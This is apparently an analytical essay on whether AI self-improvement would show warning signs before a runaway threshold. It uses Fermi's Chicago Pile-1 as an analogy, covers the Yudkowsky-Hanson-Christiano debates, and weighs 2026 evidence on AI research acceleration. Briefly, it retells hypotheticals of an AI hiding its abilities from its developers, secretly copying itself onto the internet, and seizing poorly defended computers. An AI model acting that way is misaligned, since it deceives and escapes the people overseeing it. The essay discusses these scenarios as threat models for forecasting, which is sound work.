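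Adding delays weakens the case for visible acceleration more than any other change, because delays hide much of the early speed-up. Davidson's report mentions retraining as a possible bottleneck, but his simulation leaves out the time between developing a better AI and using it. In the earlier example of a loop with a gain of 0.9, a generation time of half a year reduces the speed-up after the first year from 61% to 24%. A laboratory could easily mistake a speed-up of that size for an unusually good year.

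## The argument that the years before the threshold can stay quiet

Yudkowsky thinks the last years before a runaway could look ordinary. He argued this in late 2008 in blog posts debating Hanson, which the two later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for AI improving itself extremely fast.) On this view, a loop just short of sustaining itself may achieve little, and a small change can then push it over the threshold.

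### Dying out or running away

Human technology has improved quickly, but the brains that improve it have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites its own methods would also be improving its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to stop quickly, because each improvement leads to too few others, or to accelerate beyond human reach. A gradual climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

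One reader objected that Yudkowsky had no basis for calling a six-month takeoff unlikely, since he rejects quantitative predictions of takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without predicting a path, as astronomers can with the small region of space an asteroid would have to pass through to hit the Earth later.

But a much wider range of loop gains allows steady growth than he suggests. He is right that with fixed outside inputs, only a loop gain of exactly one gives steady exponential growth. When outside inputs grow steadily, however, as they roughly have in AI, any constant gain below one does too. Even with fixed inputs, growth doesn't have to peter out quickly, as the running example showed.

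A threshold alone is therefore not enough to keep the years before it quiet. Either the gain must pass through the range just below 1 too quickly for the multiplier to build up, or something must hide the extra speed.

### Chicago Pile-1

Yudkowsky's main example is the first nuclear reactor, which he describes in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. It corresponds to the loop gain, and physicists likewise call a reactor subcritical when *k* is below one.

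In late 1942, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach one between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod pulled out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off where he had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the count would now keep climbing, which it did, with *k* at 1.0006.

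Yudkowsky argues that a pile with a *k* of 0.9994 is almost identical to one with a *k* of 1.0006 but behaves completely differently. Anyone who assumed that layer 57 would act much like layer 56 would have been badly wrong.

Even so, the supercritical pile's intensity doubled only about once a minute, according to Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). Growth was slow because a small percentage of neutrons emerge seconds after fission, and the pile needed these delayed neutrons to sustain its reaction. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006 with all neutrons counted, but still below one for the "prompt" neutrons alone, which emerge almost instantly. Had the prompt factor passed one, the number of neutrons would have doubled in a small fraction of a second, as the Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* explains.

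The pile's threshold is different from the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons, though people sometimes confuse the two. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes that jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing available in between, and sees no obvious equivalent in AI. The pile is evidence about how a chain reaction behaves near its threshold, but gives no reason to expect a comparable leap in what AI can do.

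### What Fermi's instruments showed

A subcritical pile also multiplies neutrons. Uranium releases a few spontaneously, and each starts a chain that eventually dies out. The chains add up to the same geometric series as the feedback multiplier, so the total is 1/(1 - *k*) times the original number. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021), a history of the Manhattan Project's measurements, gives this formula. At Yudkowsky's figure of *k* = 0.9994, the pile was already multiplying its source neutrons by a factor of about 1,700.

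Fermi's team used this to predict when the pile would become critical. They left indium foil near the centre each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. A larger pile has more neutrons at its centre anyway, in proportion to the square of its radius, so Fermi divided the radius squared by the count. The result would reach zero at the layer where the pile became critical and the count became infinite.

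| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | |

The full curve reaches zero at about layer 56. A straight line through Fermi's values for layers 19 and 29 reaches zero at layer 54, so he could have predicted the critical point to within two or three layers when the pile was half built. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, remembered the predicted layer as the 51st in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum. He had agreed with Fermi to stop there, though he was tempted to be the first to start a chain reaction.

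The measurements were better than the plans. The team had designed a full sphere and was building it inside a rubberised tent, in case they had to pump out the air to reach criticality. They reached it before the sphere was finished, without pumping out the air.

The pile's first run produced about half a watt, according to Physics Today (2015). Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts and went no higher, to keep radiation outside the building well below the accepted safe dose. Nobody in the street would have noticed the approach to the threshold, but the physicists could see it in their measurements. This supports Christiano's side of the dispute, provided that somebody is measuring the right thing.

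The method is much less accurate far from the threshold. In 1944 and 1945, physicists at Los Alamos measured multiplication in uranium spheres that were too small to become critical. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the critical masses implied by the smaller spheres varied widely and that larger spheres gave better estimates. The largest gave an estimate of 50.8 kg, about a tenth above the modern value of 46.4 kg. A laboratory with a loop gain of 0.3 or 0.5 has a multiplier of only 1.4 or 2, so it is in the range where such estimates are poor.

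### Where the comparison with AI fails

Yudkowsky himself calls the analogy to nuclear fission inexact, because every fission is like the last, while no one can make the same software improvement twice. He thinks an average multiplication factor might still make sense for AI if improvements triggered others regularly enough.

A greater difficulty is that the outside inputs to AI grow several-fold a year, and nobody observes what they would have achieved without feedback. Fermi's source of neutrons grew with the amount of uranium in the pile, and he could correct for that. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how much slower Intel's engineers would work if they had to design chips using only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they received sealed computers from 2018. An AI laboratory could turn the first half of this thought experiment into a real one by giving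 some teams last year's models. This would help to measure *s*, the response of research effort to better AI, though the laboratory would still have to estimate how fast research was getting harder.

Fermi could also stop building and wait for the neutron count to settle, though this was slow near criticality. With the control rod one centimetre from the critical position, the settling time was about four hours. An AI loop with a generation time of months could need years to settle, and a laboratory with competitors will not pause to wait. The current speed of AI progress is therefore a worse guide to the loop gain than Fermi's counts were to *k*.

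The slow steps of AI research, such as training runs, are roughly analogous to delayed neutrons. If the loop's gain exceeds one only when these steps are included, they limit how fast the loop can grow. Faster steps, such as agents revising the software tools around a model, might later bring the gain above one by themselves, and growth would then speed up sharply. If Ord is right that such revisions soon stop yielding improvements, the loop would never reach this second threshold.

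### One innovation that skips the dangerous range

Suppose the loop gain has been 0.3 for years and a single discovery raises it to 1.5. Nearly all the warning then comes after the threshold is crossed. Before the discovery, feedback makes progress 43% faster than it would otherwise be, which people could easily attribute to larger budgets. Afterwards, progress accelerates. If outside inputs triple every year, λ and β are both 0.5 and improvements feed back without delay, progress is 1.7 times as fast six months after the discovery as it was just before it, and 3.6 times as fast after a year.

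To do this, the discovery would have to make research respond five times as strongly to each improvement in AI. Yudkowsky thinks small technical changes can have effects that large. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in computer Go.

*Hard Takeoff* describes another version, in which the AI suddenly gets more computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a similar number. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but every later improvement would also run on all the new hardware. He compares this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile.

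Tadepalli's model gives this some support. If AI supplies 9% of a laboratory's research labour and can do nearly every kind of research task, a ten-thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise its share to 99.9% and make *s* eleven times as large. But the AI in Yudkowsky's story starts on a small cluster, while the leading models of 2026 already run in some of the world's largest data centres and have much less room to expand. A smaller jump is still possible, such as OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the research computing that runs its coding models.

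Hanson doubts that single insights matter this much, because he thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up slowly among many makers and users. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart.

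Engelbart's failure is better evidence about office tools than about learning algorithms, where one change can improve a model at many tasks at once. Hanson also accepts that a few insights are far broader than the rest, so such a discovery would be rare but not impossible. The laboratory's staff would probably learn of it from their own tests within weeks or months, but outsiders might see nothing until the next release.

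### Early systems that run out of improvements

An AI can improve itself for a while and then stop. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) applied to its own code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. The next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain levels off at 25%. In this example *k* is 0.2, so the multiplier is 1.25, which turns the original 20% gain into 25%.

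EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, went further. It could revise its rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It designed fleets that won a championship in a space war game, although it had never played a human. Lenat weeded out bad rules, but EURISKO still ran out of improvements.

The quiet years before the threshold would be a series of such bursts. Each system would build on human design, improve the parts it understands and then stall. Outsiders would see a one-off gain in efficiency, and staff would see their agents find fewer and fewer improvements. Both may conclude that self-improvement always stalls, just before a system arrives that can improve enough of its own design to keep going. Yudkowsky expects most AIs never to take off. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he writes that such a loop can "bottleneck for a billion years".

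Christiano points out that people and AI improve AI together. When the AI runs out of improvements, people can supply new ideas and remove obstacles so that it can find more. EURISKO is a weak counterexample because it had only one human partner, who was limited to the computers of his day.

AI research in 2026 looks more like Christiano's account, with agents doing a growing share of the work and people doing the rest. The years before the threshold could still stay quiet if some human task resists automation for a long time, because a strict bottleneck can hold the loop gain near zero until that task is automated. In that case, a low measured gain shows only that current models can make few improvements, and the next model may be able to make many more.

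### Abilities that arrive together

Yudkowsky's other main comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he drafted in 2006, he remarks that other animals had no hint that humans would one day build tanks. He also argues that the range from "village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. On this view, an AI could spend a long time below human level and then cross the human range quickly.

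Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) looks for quantitative evidence in the same history. Human ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, and he takes this as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. If he is right, returns to intelligence did not diminish on the way to human level. But that evidence concerns reproductive success, which is very different from returns to AI research.

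In *Hard Takeoff* he concludes only that the comparison "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago, long enough for many separate changes to add up. In 2021 he argued more confidently that evolution had found general intelligence without selecting for science or engineering, so a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to unlock many abilities at once. Another participant in the 2022 exchange between Soares and Christiano added that humans didn't need new brain parts for each science, and that the modern sciences all appeared within a few centuries.

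Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not trying to make anything useful. He also expects AI to gain different abilities at different times, and guesses that it will surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpasses them at AI research. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI would be unusually good at programming, because people have no part of the brain specialised for code. But Christiano noted that by 2022 coding models were learning with much the same methods and tools as people, and seemed likely to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

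Soares then conceded that recursive self-improvement was not central to his disagreement with Christiano, and guessed that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had earlier conflated self-improvement thresholds with other critical thresholds. In his view, the threshold that matters is whichever an AI reaches first, either the kind that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not or the one for improving itself. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque model like today's. He thought self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period, though he still guessed that some self-modification would play a part.

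This concession makes Chicago Pile-1 much less relevant to his position, because general ability can jump without a chain reaction of improvements. It also makes the loop gain a less reliable warning. A laboratory could correctly measure a gain of 0.4 and then train a model that was far better at almost everything, including research. The staff might see signs in smaller test models if the new abilities appeared at that scale. The public would see one release that was much better than the last across many fields.

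### Difficulty that cancels the extra speed

Progress could also stay on trend because research gets harder just as AI begins to help more. In the running example, technology grows at 30% a year without feedback. If the loop gain rises to 0.5 while β doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, technology still grows at 30%. Benchmark scores would follow a straight line, but staff would notice that they relied on AI more and more to keep the same pace.

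An increase in β can hide a moderate loop gain, but this explanation becomes implausible near the threshold. For growth to stay at 30% with a gain of 0.9, β would have to be ten times its original value. At the threshold, feedback fully offsets the difficulty that β measures, so growth in outside inputs raises the rate of progress by 24% a year. Growth could stay constant only if research became even harder at that moment.

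Slower growth in outside inputs hides the approach to the threshold better. With β unchanged, technology keeps growing at 30% a year if growth in outside inputs falls from 40% a year to 20% as the gain reaches 0.5, and to 4% as it reaches 0.9. At a gain of one, technology can keep growing at that rate with no growth in outside inputs. A laboratory short of chips or money could therefore reach the threshold with no change in its rate of progress.

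Observers who follow spending as well as benchmarks could still notice the feedback. If hiring and investment slow but progress does not, something else must be driving progress, and feedback is an obvious candidate. Fermi made a similar correction when he allowed for the size of the pile. The correction is much less certain for AI, because an unusually good year of human ideas would look the same.

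### Acceleration inside one company

In November 2008, Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that keeps its best tools for itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He meant the story as a challenge, since he could recall no small team that had suddenly gained power this way. He counted only three bursts in human history in which tools improved one another enough to change the world's growth rate for long.

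In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky tells a similar story about AI. A laboratory, which he calls DeepMind, uses a model on a dozen internal experiments. It applies the next version to the model's own design, gets a much better model and gives that model ten times the computing power. The staff debate whether to alert someone outside and decide against it. The new AI then hides its abilities from them and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky offers this as one possibility among many, to show that a capable precursor need not visibly affect the world.

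Until the AI begins to deceive its makers, the acceleration is hidden only from outsiders. The company's researchers would see it in their work, as Fermi's team did in their neutron counts. The company also has to keep the secret while rivals hire its staff and study its products. Hanson thinks such leaks explain why farming and industry produced less dominant winners than some earlier innovations, such as our form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other.

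Christiano expects AI revenue to make the acceleration visible. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. The prediction could fail if a company kept its best models for research and funded itself with investors' money, or if AI became good at AI research well before it was useful elsewhere. Outsiders would then depend on what the company chose to publish about its research.

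## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

AI companies published a good deal about their own research in 2026, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. Counts of merged code measure activity, and uplift measures how much AI tools help researchers. Neither shows that models are improving faster, because the extra work may be of little use or a shortage of some other input may limit research. Evidence about the rate of progress has to come from the models' test scores. Even if that rate has risen, AI may not be the cause.

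### What the tools do for researchers

METR ran the best-designed test of uplift in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers nevertheless thought AI had made them about 20% faster, as Kwa (2026) notes in an analysis of uplift at Anthropic. The tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate the effect of late-2026 agents, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI. The misjudgement still matters because most later uplift figures rely on people's estimates of their own speed.

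*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reports that a later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Eventually developers wanted to use AI so much that METR could not run another randomised trial, so it surveyed engineers and researchers instead. In the survey, published in May 2026, they estimated their uplift at 1.4 to 2 times.

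Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, with a median estimate that AI had multiplied their output by four. The company also reported a figure of about four in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on tests and risks released with the model. In the same card, it put the effect on overall AI progress "well short of" a doubling and said that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgement.

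Both statements could be true, since research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55. A fourfold uplift would then make research about 2.1 times as fast, which is not "well short" of two. Either Anthropic discounted its staff's answers or it thought computing power mattered more than Greenblatt does.

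Readers could reasonably discount the survey answers. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company survey more people, frame the questions differently and offer finer-grained answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which matters when so few people respond.

### More code and better choices

Activity has grown by much more than anyone's estimate of uplift. Favaro and Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

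Kwa tries to infer uplift from this figure. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work substitute for each other to the degree that economists usually assume, eight times the code means the square root of eight, or 2.8, times the research output. The surprise is how little this depends on the assumption:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up while coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
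|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had sped up enormously. The extra code adds little value, but the speed-up also frees time for other work. These two effects almost cancel when code output rises by a factor of eight, though they would not at a factor of two or fifty. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

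The calculation is much more sensitive to what the code is worth. In the 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The middle of that range would make Anthropic's real increase 4.4 times. After also allowing for AI helping less with the code that matters most, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People may also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their experiments. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

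AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports on a study from October in which coding agents used outside the laboratories increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people still had to review the code. Human review was also a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Better research decisions would ease a more serious constraint, the limited number of chips a laboratory has for experiments. Anthropic compared models' choices with those of its researchers, and the models did better, but the comparison used cases where the researchers had taken a wrong turn. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is a fairer comparison. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 recruited experts. Both groups designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as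 the best human attempt on each task, and this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

*TasteVal* measures skill, and it is strong evidence against the idea that research taste is a bottleneck on which AI has made little progress, at least for tasks that fit inside a test. But the recruited experts may be weaker than a leading laboratory's own staff, and a laboratory benefits only if it lets the model make research choices.

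### Trends across the industry

Test scores across the industry did start rising faster, but the clearest change came in 2024, before agents could have done much to cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three measures, including the ECI, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and laboratories train them heavily by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. These models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

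The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

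METR's time horizon shows a similar change. It measures the length of software tasks, in human expert time, that a model completes about half the time. For years it doubled about every 210 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, which he read as progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. A later estimate in *METR Time Horizons* was about three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the 210-day rate.

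By early 2026 the test was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough that a large acceleration could go undetected or appear in the estimates when none had happened.

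In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

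A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This does not strictly contradict the October report, because feedback can contribute a good deal while progress stays on trend if research is also getting harder. But he gave no measurement, and frequent releases do not by themselves show faster progress. The October index is better evidence about the rate of progress up to that point.

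### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR studied it from August to October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

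The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for both public and unreleased models. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

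With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would weaken the evidence for acceleration more, because low starting scores would exaggerate the later rise.

Readers cannot check most of the case because Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so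 the removed material does not contain a simple proof.

Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

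The speedup factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI research is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

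### What caused the acceleration

The simplest explanation for the acceleration would be faster growth in training compute, since steady growth produces only steady progress. On METR's graph, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, which implies that they gained about 15 a year before the acceleration. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as the ECI, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, the difference is three extra doublings a year. For training compute to supply all three, its growth would have had to rise from four- or fivefold a year to more than thirtyfold. METR saw the real figures and, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

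One unusually large model could still have caused a jump that looks like a faster trend. Todd considered this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it may have been about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up. Todd did not think more productive researchers were the main cause at that stage.

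The scores of unreleased models suggest that the rise was more than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single step at Mythos could explain the public models' scores. But the later internal models kept improving at the faster rate, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump might still account for part of the rise. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points well.

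A more serious objection is that the recent speedup came from reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, responded to METR's report by comparing companies. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such change at that time. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and also roughly doubled the slope. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. On this account, Anthropic benefited from training reasoning models at large scale a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents had little to do with its acceleration.

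This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than feedback does. An improvement in AI takes months to lead to further improvements through faster research. For feedback to have started the acceleration, AI would have had to speed up research noticeably by the summer of 2025, but as late as that autumn Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from AI at only about 1.25. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

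METR's view requires AI's contribution to progress to have grown while other contributions shrank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and in one calculation they assume the factor was 1.2 in May. If total progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate throughout, the contribution from everything else must have fallen from 0.7 to 0.2 in six months, while AI's rose from 0.2 to 0.7. This could happen, since the easy gains from a new training method run out. But it would be a convenient coincidence for the two changes to cancel out, and nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require one. A year of scattered scores is too little data to tell whether the trend was straight or curved, so the choice between the two explanations depends largely on evidence that METR saw and the public did not.

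One cross-check is to estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI must have multiplied researchers' labour to produce a given speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps two to three. If computing power for experiments matters about as much to algorithmic research as labour does, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends up with an uplift of about ten.

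In informal reports, Anthropic's staff say they get an uplift of about twelve from the latest internal models. This is close to the required ten, but developers in 2025 judged their own speed badly, so the agreement should be treated with caution. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter is only 2.5. Better models and help with tasks other than code might have raised uplift to ten by October, but only if it rose very fast. If AI contributed less to the speed-up, most of the gap would also disappear, because the required uplift grows steeply with the speed-up it has to explain.

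### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times as this evidence came in. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then all AI research during 2027. The earliest of several milestones its members have since forecast is the automated coder, AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

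*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up progress less before that point. Most of the change came from better modelling rather than new observations. In the new model, faster coding helps less and less as a laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, and further acceleration depends on AI getting better at choosing which experiments to run.

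Progress was then faster than the new model had predicted. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizon as a main reason. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. These changes were based on how fast coding ability was growing, not on a measured speed-up in AI research.

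In August the group began to forecast from uplift. Its simple method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, expected this difference to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The difference then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. The group's overall forecasts hardly changed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario in February, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

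Kokotajlo and his coauthors changed their minds in November because of METR's report. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by then was less than 4%. *AI 2027* had placed that level of AI-driven acceleration five months later. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

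The shorter forecasts depend only partly on METR's 80%. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, they lose some of their support but keep the rest, as long as the faster trend continues. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding the condition that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May pushed the date back, because it implies slower growth than most of those runs contain. But extending Anthropic's recent rate of progress with no further acceleration also gives a date in the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028.

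### Christiano's prediction and the revenue

In his 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, it would be producing hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion. If METR is roughly right, Anthropic is near that doubling, so the prediction can almost be tested.

Revenue is the closest thing to a measurement of AI progress. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold each year and was in the range of $10 billion early in 2026, with more than $2.5 billion of it coming from its coding agent. However, according to an October report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger, OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier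 projections.

But Christiano was talking about the value AI produces, not its revenue. Customers who pay a dollar for AI presumably expect more than a dollar's benefit, and many people use it without paying, but some companies pay for tools that have yet to do them any good. Annualised revenue also multiplies a recent month by twelve, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year. If the value is two or three times the revenue, Christiano's lower figure is about right. His median requires a ratio of nearly ten, at least on July's revenue, and nobody has shown that the ratio is that high.

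The test also depends on AI doubling the pace of research, and it is unclear whether that has happened. Judging by Google DeepMind's index, it has not happened across the industry, and the share of Anthropic's acceleration that comes from AI is disputed. If the doubling comes in 2027, revenue could be several times higher by then. Even so, the record so far is evidence against a scenario in which AI transforms its own development but earns little elsewhere. Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would block most of the profits looks wrong, at least for software.

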